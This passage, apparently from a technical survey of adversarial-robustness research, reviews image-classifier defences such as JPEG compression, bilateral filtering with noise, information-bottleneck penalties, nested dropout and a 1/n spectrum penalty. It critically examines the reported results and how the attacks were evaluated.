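g[k] = λₖ Σₙ xₙ cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N), with λ₀ = √(1/N) and λₖ = √(2/N) for k > 0.

Applying the discrete cosine transform along the rows and then the columns of each block gives 64 coefficients, which range from the average brightness to the finest pattern. JPEG then divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds to the nearest whole number. This quantisation causes most of the loss. To reconstruct the image, the decoder multiplies by the step sizes and inverts the transform.

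With the standard brightness table at quality 50, JPEG rounds each block's average coefficient to a multiple of 16 and the coefficient of its finest pattern to a multiple of 99. If an attacker brightens a whole block by 8 levels, the average coefficient rises by 64, which is four steps of 16, so the change survives in full. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 8 at random, each coefficient changes by only about 8, and the finest pattern's coefficient, which is close to zero in most images, rounds back to zero. Even if the attacker chooses the direction of every 8-level change to match the finest pattern, its coefficient moves by only about 53, barely past the 49.5 needed to survive rounding. The same rounding also removes the image's own fine texture.

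Rounding can also enlarge a change. With a step of 40, an image coefficient of 31 rounds to 40. If the attacker lowers it by 5, to 26, it still rounds to 40 and the attack has no effect. If the attacker lowers it by 12, to 19, it rounds to 0, so a change of 12 becomes a change of 40.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) applied JPEG compression to the input of a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 and attacked it with L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. Accuracy was 70.3% on clean images. An attack that didn't account for JPEG reduced accuracy only to 65.7%, but the strongest 10-step attack that did account for it reduced accuracy to 5.2%. With 400 steps, accuracy fell to 0.26% on a subset of 5,000 images.

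The rounding step in JPEG compression has a zero derivative almost everywhere, which stalls a naive gradient attack, so attackers replace it with a smooth approximation. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for protecting photographs against deepfake generators, uses such an approximation to shift its perturbation into the low and middle frequencies that survive compression. Accounting for JPEG does not always fully restore an attack's success rate. In *DRIFT* (2026), which attacks robot-control models with an adversarial patch, JPEG at quality 50 cut the success rate to 2%, and including JPEG in the attack's optimisation raised it only to 28.7%.

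Neural codecs trained to produce realistic images also resist attacks better than JPEG does. Räber and colleagues tested one codec under the 400-step attack and measured 19.2% accuracy with high realism and 7.7% with low realism. But accuracy on clean images was only 62.0% even at high realism, and placing that codec in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench made all of them less accurate.

### Bilateral filters and Gaussian noise

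A bilateral filter replaces each pixel p with a weighted average of its neighbours q, giving more weight to neighbours that are close by and similar in brightness:

I′(p) = (1/W) Σ_q I(q) · exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−|I(p) − I(q)|² / 2σᵣ²).

W makes the weights sum to one, σₛ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and σᵣ sets how quickly it falls with difference in brightness. Stalder and colleagues apply the filter repeatedly, mostly with a 3 × 3 window, σₛ = 10 and σᵣ = 0.05.

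Suppose an attacker adds a checkerboard of +8 and −8 brightness levels to a flat grey area. The four side neighbours of each pixel differ from it by 16 levels, or 0.063, and get a weight of about 0.46. The pixel itself and its four diagonal neighbours get a weight of about 1. The filtered perturbation is then

(5 − 4 × 0.46) / (5 + 4 × 0.46) ≈ 0.47

of its original size, and a second pass reduces it to about 9%. Across an edge with a contrast of 0.3, the brightness weight is about 10⁻⁸, so the two sides hardly mix and the edge stays sharp. The filter does average away faint texture, such as fur in soft light, and it leaves a uniform brightening of the whole area unchanged.

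Adding Gaussian noise to an image leaves the adversarial change δ in place, and in a linear classifier δ still shifts the score by w·δ. Stalder and colleagues add noise with a variance of 0.032 to CIFAR-10 images. Its standard deviation is 0.18, or about 46 brightness levels, which is nearly six times the attacker's limit of 8. Noise this strong more likely helps through training, because a network that has to classify very noisy images cannot rely on differences of a few brightness levels. Goodfellow and colleagues gained almost nothing from training with noise, but they limited the noise to the size of the attack. Stronger noise also hides real detail.

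### Are adversarial changes mostly high-frequency?

Blurring and JPEG compression would be good defences if attacks worked mainly through high frequencies and the evidence for the correct label lay in low ones. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which DCT frequencies of a perturbation most affected a network's output. In ordinary networks, these were high frequencies for CIFAR-10 but low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and its smaller version, Tiny ImageNet. They attribute the belief that attacks are mainly high-frequency partly to the early success of such filters, mostly on CIFAR-10.

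Maiya and colleagues also restricted PGD to chosen frequencies by zeroing the other DCT coefficients of the gradient at each step. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was more vulnerable to high-frequency attacks and the adversarially trained one to low-frequency attacks. On the larger datasets, people could not see the low-frequency changes either. The restriction is only approximate for L∞ attacks, because taking the sign of the gradient puts some energy back into other frequencies.

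*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also finds that vulnerability varies by dataset, with CIFAR models vulnerable at both low and high frequencies and Tiny ImageNet models mainly at low ones. In *Toward Few-step Adversarial Training from a Frequency Perspective*, Wang, Cornelius and colleagues (2020) visualised perturbations on CIFAR-10 that contained both high and low frequencies, and concluded that removing either would not be an effective defence.

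The frequencies that attacks use also depend on the classifier's architecture. Chen and colleagues found that attacks on convolutional networks worked through middle and high frequencies, while attacks on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, worked through low and middle ones. They saw the convolutional pattern on Tiny ImageNet too, which is hard to reconcile with Maiya and colleagues' result. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues filtered attacks only after computing them, so they measured which frequencies attacks use when unrestricted.

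A defender needs to know how much damage an attacker can do using only the frequencies that the filter keeps. The evidence conflicts for models that combine images and text. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found low-frequency attacks inefficient against CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD attacks confined to low frequencies succeeded against vision-language models on 79% of 400 samples, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

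*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used several kinds of wavelet to split images into narrower bands, which allows more selective filtering, but still could not fully separate the perturbation from the image.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether ImageNet networks that rely on low frequencies are more robust to adversarial attacks. In up to half of the training images, they scrambled the phases outside a chosen frequency band, so that only that band carried useful structure. Training networks to rely on low frequencies in this way gave at most modest gains in robustness under PGD, and training on ordinary filtered images gave none.

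Pushing networks towards a middle frequency band that matters for human vision reduced their robustness. Yet across networks trained to imitate human brain activity, reliance on that band correlated strongly with robustness gains (0.98). Changing the frequencies a network uses does little to make it robust, although robust networks may use different frequencies from fragile ones.

### Combining noise with a bilateral filter

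The most favourable recent evidence for simple preprocessing comes from Stalder and colleagues (CVPR 2026). They consider the region around an image, within the attack radius r, where the network gets the answer wrong but a person would get it right. They fix the region's total volume V and ask which shape would be worst for each defence.

An ideal filter leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks any deviation from them. If it halves every deviation, an attack of length r reaches the network with length r/2, so only wrong points within r/2 of the image are dangerous. The worst case is a thin filament of wrong points that runs from the edge of the attack region to close to the image. Such a filament can defeat the filter if

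V > (1 − λ) · r · S,

where λ is the smallest factor by which the filter multiplies a deviation (0.5 in this example) and S is the cross-section of the thinnest filament that the decision boundary allows.

Adding noise moves the attacked image to a random point nearby. If the region of misclassified points is a thin filament, the image will almost always leave it, but if the region is a large, compact ball, the image may stay inside. Filters fail on regions of a different shape, so using both defences should stop more attacks than using either alone.

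This is a reason to expect the two to complement each other, but it does not predict the size of the gain. The bilateral filter also differs from the ideal because it does not weaken a smooth brightening. Finally, the theory assumes the network's errors are fixed, but in the experiments the network trains with the preprocessor, which changes where its errors are.

For the ablation, Stalder and colleagues trained a small network, EfficientNet-B0, on CIFAR-10 with each preprocessor active in both training and testing. The L∞ budget was 0.03, just under 8/255, and the L2 budget was 0.51. In the table, APGD used 10 steps. EoT-PGD averages gradients over random draws, and C&W, Carlini and Wagner's attack, searches for a small L2 change.

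| Defence | Clean | FGSM | APGD, L∞ | EoT-PGD, L∞ | APGD, L2 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 70.0% | 12.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% | 43.0% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 30.8% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% | 41.8% |
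| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| Noise, then filter, with more passes at test time | 67.4% | 43.9% | 47.3% | 30.8% | 65.1% | 56.6% |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 40.3% | 58.6% | 20.9% |

Under FGSM, the filter alone adds 6.5 points and noise alone adds 19.3, while noise followed by the filter adds 30.4, more than the sum of 25.8. Stalder and colleagues call this effect supralinear, and it holds for all of the five attacks except L2. The excess is clearest under the L∞ version of APGD, at about ten points. Filtering before adding noise removes most of the excess, although the argument about shapes applies to either order. Filtering second also smooths out some of the added noise, which probably accounts for part of the benefit.

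The filter and JPEG compression give almost no protection on their own against iterative L∞ attacks. The strongest version of the combined defence, which uses 50 filter passes at test time instead of 10, roughly matches a form of adversarial training that takes little compute under FGSM and APGD in L∞. It does much better under C&W but almost ten points worse under EoT-PGD, the only attack in the table that averages over the defence's randomness.

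### How the attacks handled the randomness

A random defence gives a slightly different gradient each time, so an attacker should average over many draws. APGD used one draw per step and EoT-PGD used two. Averaging two independent draws reduces the random error in the gradient by only about 29%. For the combined defence with 10 passes, accuracy fell from 36.5% under APGD to 18.9% under EoT-PGD. EoT-PGD's 50 steps may explain some of that drop, but the result is little evidence that two draws were enough.

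Stalder and colleagues also designed their own attack, TABPDA, which computes the gradient on an image that has been filtered but has no added noise. They argue that this image is the preprocessor's average output because the noise has a mean of zero. This is true for a linear filter but generally not for a bilateral filter, whose weights depend on pixel differences that the noise changes greatly.

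### Results on stronger models

Stalder and colleagues then added noise and filtering to the adversarial training of wide residual networks (WRNs), the standard large models for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and under a version that averages over random draws. Stalder and colleagues do not state how many draws they used.

| Model | Preprocessor | Clean | AutoAttack | Averaged AutoAttack |
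|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | No | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| WRN-28-4 | Yes | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | No | 88.96% | 61.60% | – |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | Yes | 88.24% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | No | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | Yes | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, published result | No | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
| WRN-82-12 | Yes | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
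| Best earlier model | No | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

Stalder and colleagues trained the smaller models themselves, both with and without the preprocessor. For these models, the gain is 8 to 9 points under standard AutoAttack and 4 to 6.5 points under the averaged version. These gains are large for a step that adds little computation, but each figure comes from a single training run.

The largest model scores 74.32%, which is 0.6 points above the previous best, but its score under the averaged attack is 73.00%, which is below the previous best. RobustBench also excludes classifiers with random components, so this is not a leaderboard result. The evidence for efficiency is stronger, since training the model took about 35% of the computation used for the previous best.

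The preprocessor also improved the accuracy of WRN-28-4 and WRN-28-10 by at least 5.5 points under each of four other attacks, including TABPDA, at the standard budgets. At larger budgets, the apparent gain grew under the other attacks but not under TABPDA. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the bilateral filter causes some gradient masking at these larger budgets.

The supralinear effect did not appear on Imagenet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Under APGD at about 4/255, accuracy was 10.9% with no defence, 27.0% with the filter, 38.2% with noise and 37.9% with noise followed by the filter. Stalder and colleagues suggest that either method alone may provide most of the available gain.

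### Does training take the protection back?

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that training a classifier to handle random preprocessing weakens the protection that preprocessing provides. A classifier F is invariant to a random transformation t if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input and every random draw. Preprocessing cannot protect an invariant classifier because it changes none of the classifier's predictions. But defenders train on transformed images to make the network more invariant, because the preprocessing would otherwise lower accuracy on clean images.

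Their example has a single input x. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The best classifier is the sign of x. The attacker can shift x by up to ε towards the wrong side. The defence adds a random θ to x, with mean 1 and variance σ². Retraining subtracts 1 to correct for the mean of θ, and the defender takes a majority vote over many draws of θ.

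With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the undefended classifier has an accuracy of Φ(1) on clean inputs and Φ(0.5) under attack, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise raises the total variance to 2, so after retraining these accuracies become Φ(1/√2) and Φ(0.5/√2). Before retraining, the two classes have means of 2 and 0, and the accuracy is the average over both.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
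|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, before retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, after retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retraining and majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which counts only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Noise improves this measure, but retraining removes part of the gain and voting removes the rest. They prove that robustness strictly falls as invariance rises in this setting. Noise never improves robust accuracy here under the usual definition, which counts every test input. It seems to help only because it makes the classifier mislabel many of the vulnerable inputs before any attack, which excludes them from Gao and colleagues' measure.

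They found the same trade-off in image classifiers on Imagenette, another ten-class subset of ImageNet. One defence applied up to six random transformations in sequence. Fine-tuning on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, attacks meant to produce a particular wrong class almost always failed before fine-tuning but succeeded much more often afterwards. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, their summary of the work, reports no evidence that such defences work against white-box attackers, though noise can hinder attackers who have few queries.

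The 2026 study does not cite this argument, which applies only partly to its results. Stalder and colleagues measured accuracy on all test images and trained their network with noise, yet noise alone raised accuracy under the APGD attack from 0.2% to 25.5%. The one-dimensional example cannot produce such a gain, because training can only move its threshold. A deep network can also learn to respond less sharply to small changes. If its prediction stays the same under noise much larger than the attack, that stability may be a form of robustness, and randomised smoothing uses this idea to provide a guarantee.

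If so, most of the protection comes from training with noise, and the noise at test time may add little. To check this, one could train a network with noise and then attack it with the noise switched off, or with a vote over many noise draws, as Gao and colleagues did with 500. The 2026 ablation used noise in both training and testing or in neither, so it does not show how much of the protection would remain in either test.

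### Compression before and after an attack

Compression can also help attackers, according to Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. They consider an attacker who alters an image after a platform has compressed it. The attacker computes the gradient at the compressed image and adds the perturbation there, without needing to optimise through the compression.

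Their explanation is that compression brings an image closer to the decision boundary. They sampled points around 100 correctly classified images and compressed each point at different JPEG qualities. As quality fell from 95 to 10, the network classified fewer of the points correctly, and the average margin shrank.

It is less clear how much compression helps an attacker. Evans and colleagues report in their text that FGSM reduces a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy to 23.4% on uncompressed images and 8.5% on compressed ones. Their table gives 10.03% and 8.46% at what it lists as the same budget, a difference of less than two points. When they varied the budget, the gap under FGSM shrank from 3.9 points at 0.02 to 0.7 at 0.08, although they describe it as growing. The difference was larger on six adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models, whose accuracy under PGD was 4.5 to 8.2 points lower on compressed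 images.

Compression itself may account for some of this. JPEG alone, at a lower quality setting than in the attacks, reduced an ImageNet network's accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%, and the attack budget does not count the change that compression has already made. Evans and colleagues do not report the adversarially trained models' accuracy on compressed images without an attack, so the effect of compression cannot be separated from any added vulnerability.

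Reversing the order helped the defender. When the CIFAR-100 images were attacked first and then compressed, accuracy rose from 23.38% to 45.86%, still well below the clean accuracy of 79.26%. That attack did not account for the compression. Neither did the ImageNet attack that left JPEG with 65.7% accuracy, which a better-informed attack then reduced to almost nothing.

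## Regularisation that controls where information is carried

Filters and codecs discard part of an image before the network receives it. A training penalty can instead make the network discard information as it computes, or carry most of the information in particular components. The best-known penalty of this kind, the information bottleneck, limits mutual information.

### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

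The mutual information between an input X and a representation Z measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Z) = Σ p(x, z) · log[ p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z)) ].

For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum, and logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits. If X and Z are independent, then p(x, z) = p(x) p(z), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero. If the network computes Z from X without randomness and Z has eight equally likely values, Z carries three bits of information about the image. Identifying one of ten equally likely classes takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, whereas a raw CIFAR-10 image occupies 24,576 bits.

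A classifier therefore needs very little of the image. The information bottleneck objective rewards a representation for information about the label Y and charges it for information about the input:

maximise I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X).

The coefficient β sets the penalty for each bit of information the network keeps. This penalty is meant to make the network discard the attacker's change along with everything else the task does not require. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues, 2024) gives this rationale and describes perturbations as redundant information.

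Computing either term exactly would require the distribution of Z over all possible images. The variational version replaces each term with a bound that training can optimise. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, derive both bounds. If q(y | z) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y, then

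I(Z; Y) ≥ E[ log q(y | z) ] + H(Y).

The expectation is minus the cross-entropy, and the entropy of the labels, H(Y), is constant. Ordinary training therefore already raises this bound. For the other term, the designer picks a reference distribution r(z) that does not depend on the image, and

I(Z; X) ≤ E[ KL( p(z | x) ‖ r(z) ) ].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of z for one image differs from the reference. The training loss is the cross-entropy plus β times the average divergence.

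In the usual continuous version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each component of z, then samples the component from the normal distribution they define. The divergence from a standard normal reference is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). It is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, and a component with these values for every image carries no information about the image. A component with μ = 1 and s = 0.1 has a divergence of 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. The network can reduce the divergence by moving the means for different images closer together or by adding more noise.

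### Why less information need not mean less sensitivity

Mutual information depends on probabilities, not distances. If a one-bit code records whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, moving the pixel from 0.499 to 0.501 flips the code. A code that records whether the pixel's brightness level is odd or even also carries at most one bit, but changing the brightness by one level flips it on every image. Conversely, dividing every pixel by 1,000 shrinks every perturbation a thousandfold but loses no information, because multiplying by 1,000 restores the original.

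Suppose a defender replaces a ten-class classifier's logits with the predicted class label. The output then carries at most 3.3 bits, about the least a ten-class classifier can use, but every prediction is unchanged, so the same adversarial inputs still work. The only gain is gradient masking, because the input gradient is now zero almost everywhere.

In the variational version, a change that moves the mean by much less than the noise scale s has little effect on z. But the penalty is averaged only over training images, so it does not stop the network from giving an image and a slightly altered copy very different means. Training may still favour smoother representations in practice, so experiments are needed to determine whether a bottleneck helps.

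### IB-RAR

Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, apply the bottleneck objective to several layers at once. Writing Tₗ for the output of layer l, they minimise

cross-entropy + α Σ I(X; Tₗ) − β Σ I(Y; Tₗ).

The method replaces mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is easier to estimate from a batch of images. The criterion measures how closely the similarities between inputs match the similarities between their representations. Because similarity depends on distance, the objection to mutual information applies less strictly to this criterion. The method also ranks the channels of the last convolutional layer by their dependence on the label and switches off the lowest 5%.

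Xu and colleagues trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with 10-step PGD at 8/255. They first penalised one part of the network at a time. Penalising any of the first four convolutional blocks gave a robust accuracy of 0.05% or less. Penalising the fifth block gave 8.25%, and the first two fully connected layers gave 9.85% and 3.27%. Penalising these last three parts together gave 35.86%, while penalising all layers gave 25.61%. Clean accuracy was 91% to 92% in both cases.

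Xu and colleagues present 35.86% as a result that needs no prior knowledge of adversarial examples. However, they chose the layers by their accuracy under PGD, the attack that also produced the headline figure. They then removed parts of the method in turn:

| Training | VGG16, clean | VGG16, PGD | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.99% | 0.10% | 92.19% | 0.00% |
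| With the input penalty | 41.69% | 0.16% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| With the label reward | 91.50% | 0.06% | 92.75% | 0.00% |
| With the channel mask | 89.41% | 0.16% | 92.41% | 0.00% |
| With penalty and reward | 92.03% | 12.39% | 93.32% | 3.85% |
| With all three | 91.50% | 35.86% | 93.13% | 5.37% |

Limiting information about the input does not help by itself. It more than halves VGG16's clean accuracy and reduces ResNet-18 to random guessing, so ResNet-18 scores 10% with or without an attack. Most of the gain on VGG16 appears only when the mask is combined with the other two terms. The full method reaches only 5.37% on ResNet-18, so the headline figure depends heavily on the architecture.

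Xu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, in which PGD follows the gradient of the whole training loss instead of the cross-entropy alone. With 10 steps, this cut VGG16's accuracy from 35.86% to 15.38%, but with 100 steps accuracy was higher, at 22.64%. A well-tuned attack should do at least as much damage with more steps, so this one was probably poorly tuned. A better attack might push accuracy below 15.38%. Changing the loss more than halved accuracy, which also suggests that the cross-entropy gradient was a poor guide for the attack, a sign of gradient masking. Ordinary adversarial training of the same architecture gave 42.45% accuracy under 10-step PGD, although its clean accuracy was only 75.02%.

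### Where the bottleneck sits

In IB-RAR, only the late layers helped. In theory, a later bottleneck is better because each layer can lose information about the image but cannot regain it, which leaves less irrelevant information to remove. Szabó tested this idea on ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers in a TU Wien thesis, *Evasion Resilience in Variational Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks* (2024). The deep bottleneck comes just before the final layer. The shallow bottleneck replaces the first layers with a small encoder, which a phone could use to compress features before sending them to a server. Both bottlenecks round their values and are penalised for the estimated number of bits.

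Furutanpey and colleagues, including Szabó, published a conference version. For CIFAR-10, their deep bottleneck needed about 32 bits per image and their shallow one about 581. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ResNet-50 lost under four attacks. EAD is a variant of C&W that favours changing fewer pixels, and JSMA makes large changes to the most influential pixels.

| Attack | No bottleneck | Shallow bottleneck | Deep bottleneck |
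|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 68.6 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| EAD | 85.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| C&W | 88.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| JSMA | 85.1 | 19.6 | 16.1 |

These very large gains were probably measured with attacks that did not target the defended networks. Szabó reports generating adversarial images only on the plain ResNets and then testing the bottleneck versions on the same images, so the plain networks faced a white-box attack and the bottleneck versions faced a transfer attack. Furutanpey and colleagues write that they attacked each model separately, but their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and JSMA match those in Szabó's thesis to within 0.02 points, which suggests that they used the same transferred images.

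Transfer also explains the pattern across attacks. C&W and EAD search for the smallest change that crosses the plain network's decision boundary. A network whose boundary differs slightly, for any reason, will often classify such an image correctly. FGSM changes every image by the full amount allowed, so its images transfer better. Mądry and colleagues' network likewise withstood transferred images far better than direct attacks.

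The thesis's results also support the deep position less strongly than its conclusion suggests. It made 60 comparisons across five datasets, three networks and four attacks. The shallow bottleneck lost less accuracy in 35 of them, including all 12 on MNIST, and one was a tie. The deep bottleneck lost less in the other 24, including 11 of the 12 on ImageNet64, a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with a thousand classes. Depth may matter more on harder tasks, but these results are still only for transferred attacks.

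Szabó tested whether tighter compression gives more protection by varying the weight on the bit penalty from 0.5 to 1,000, using photographs of cats. The thesis concludes that networks retaining more bits are more vulnerable. But it also reports that accuracy on attacked images stayed roughly level until the weight reached 1,000 and then dropped sharply, as did accuracy on clean images. If tighter compression protected the networks, accuracy on attacked images should have risen at some weight.

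Another attack targeted the bottleneck by adjusting an MNIST image until its internal representation resembled that of a different image, in this case a handwritten 1. The test set contains 1,135 real images of the digit 1.

| Network | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, deep bottleneck | Labelled "1", plain | Labelled "1", deep bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.6% | 52.3% | 927 | 1,802 |
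| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 72.7% | 879 | 1,126 |
| ResNet-101 | 33.2% | 34.7% | 448 | 1,641 |

The attack steered the bottleneck networks to its target far more often than the plain ones. Szabó takes this as evidence that a bottleneck creates a new weakness. However, the attack was prepared on a bottleneck model, so the plain networks may have had the advantage of facing transferred images. A fair comparison would attack every network through its own gradients.

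### A discrete bottleneck for radio signals

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic apply a bottleneck to radio signals instead of photographs. Their classifier identifies which of six modulation schemes a signal uses, from 1,024 samples with two numbers each. An encoder turns the signal into 64 vectors, and a vector quantiser replaces each vector with one of 128 learned codewords. Choosing among 128 codewords takes 7 bits, so the quantised signal contains at most 64 × 7 = 448 bits, about 146 times fewer than the original 65,536.

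The quantiser chooses its codewords at random, giving nearby codewords a higher probability. In one design, the chosen codewords go straight to the classification layers. In the other, a decoder rebuilds the signal from them and passes it to a separate, ordinary classifier.

On clean signals, the classifier with the built-in quantiser reached 99.47% accuracy, against 100% for the ordinary classifier. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.1, its accuracy was about 90%, while the ordinary classifier's fell to about 33%. The version that rebuilds the signal did slightly better and stayed above 95% at small to medium budgets. With a similar preprocessor that has a continuous bottleneck, accuracy fell to 54% under PGD at 0.1, which suggests that the discrete step matters.

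The random choice of codeword may matter because it blocks the attack's gradient. The choice is discrete, so training needs a smooth approximation to pass gradients through it, and the randomness adds noise to whatever gradient remains. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic report results for FGSM and PGD but not for an adaptive attack that averages over many codeword draws. Attacks of that type sharply reduced the robust accuracy of noise and filtering defences on CIFAR-10. For the version that rebuilds the signal, they describe passing an already attacked waveform through the preprocessor, so the attacker may not have accounted for the preprocessor.

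The 448-bit limit also does not guarantee stability. A vector close to one codeword will stay assigned to it after a small change, but a vector midway between two can switch after a tiny one, as a JPEG coefficient does near a rounding threshold. Stability depends on how far typical signals lie from these boundaries, and clean, high-quality radio signals from six well-separated classes are a favourable case.

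### Nested dropout

A bottleneck limits the total amount of information but leaves the network free to distribute it. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, instead control how much each component carries. Ordinary dropout switches off units independently at random during training. Nested dropout draws a cut-off b and switches off every unit after it, so unit 5 is never active without units 1 to 4. The cut-off follows a geometric distribution,

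p(b) = ρ^(b−1) · (1 − ρ).

Unit j is therefore active with probability about ρ^(j−1). With ρ = 0.9, the first unit is always active, the tenth about 39% of the time and the fiftieth about 0.6%. Because only the early units are reliably active, the network learns to put the most useful information there.

Rippel and colleagues make this precise for an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Let Δ_b be the extra information gained by adding unit b to the units before it. Training then maximises, approximately,

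Δ₁ + Σ P(cut-off ≥ b) · Δ_b, summed over b from 2.

The weights P(cut-off ≥ b) shrink as b grows, so a bit of information counts for more in an earlier unit. For a linear autoencoder with perpendicular, unit-length directions, the only optimal solution is provably the principal components in order of variance. Without nested dropout, any invertible linear mixture of those components reconstructs the input equally well. Nested dropout thus extends PCA's ordering to the representations deep networks learn.

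This ordering has the same limits as an ordering of the input. It fixes which units carry the most information, but does not restrict how strongly those units respond to a small change in the image. An attacker can target the first few units, which the classifier will rely on heavily. Discarding the later units at test time could remove some fragile features, as PCA truncation does on digits.

Rippel and colleagues used nested dropout for fast retrieval and adjustable compression. *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) applies it inside classifiers to stop them memorising wrong training labels. Combined with a step in which two networks select training examples for each other, it reached 84.5% accuracy on a set of animal photographs with real labelling errors, against 83.4% for the best earlier method. Wrong training labels are a different problem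 from images altered at test time, and neither study tested nested dropout against an attack.

### A penalty that imposes a 1/n spectrum

The variances of a layer's principal components, called its spectrum, show how the layer's activity is distributed, from a few dominant patterns to many faint ones. Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and found that the nth largest variance was roughly proportional to 1/n. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) asked whether imposing the same 1/n spectrum on artificial networks would make them harder to attack.

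Unlike mutual information, the spectrum has a theoretical link to sensitivity. Stringer and colleagues proved that, for a representation to vary smoothly with the input, its variances must fall faster than n^−(1 + 2/d), where d is the dimension of the set of inputs. A simplified argument shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose that component n responds to the input like a wave with frequency f and variance n^−α, so its squared slope is proportional to f² · n^−α. The number of different waves with frequencies up to f grows as f^d, which gives the nth wave a frequency of about n^(1/d). The squared slopes then add up to

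Σ n^(2/d − α),

which is finite only if α > 1 + 2/d. When d is large, the threshold approaches 1. With a slower decay, the steep, fast-varying components have too much weight. The result concerns infinitely many neurons, however, and a finite network can have a 1/n spectrum and still respond steeply in some direction.

Nassar and colleagues take α = 1 and leave the nine largest variances free. They set a target γₙ = κ/n that matches the tenth variance, and for a layer of N neurons they add to the loss

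(β/N) Σ [ (λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1) ], summed over n ≥ 10,

where λₙ is the actual variance. If λₙ is twice its target, the bracket equals 1 + 1 = 2. If it is half the target, the bracket equals 0.25. The penalty is thus harsher on a spectrum that falls too slowly. To save computation, they find the principal directions once per pass through the training data and estimate the variances along them for each batch.

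The experiments used networks trained on clean MNIST digits and attacked with FGSM and 40-step PGD, with three random seeds. According to the accuracy curves, the penalty made a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons much more robust. It also spread the network's variance over many more components. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, penalising only the last layer had no effect, but penalising all three helped. In a small convolutional network, penalising the last layer alone helped about as much as penalising all the layers.

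Nassar and colleagues also forced every component of the second hidden layer to have equal variance, the slowest possible decay. This made the fully connected network more fragile, and a 1/n penalty on the last layer did not fix this. Robustness therefore depends on how the network produces its final representation as well as on that representation's spectrum.

They describe the gains as far from the state of the art. The study used no attack stronger than 40-step PGD and no adaptive or gradient-free attack, so gradient masking remains possible. Its only dataset is the one on which defences most often look good. In the most informative comparison, a penalty on the input gradient gave more robustness than the 1/n penalty. The networks it produced did not have 1/n spectra, so such a spectrum is not necessary for robustness. On images with random noise the gap narrowed, and the convolutional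 networks with the 1/n penalty did better. Random noise tests average sensitivity rather than sensitivity in the worst direction, which is what an attacker looks for.

### Concentration creates sensitive directions

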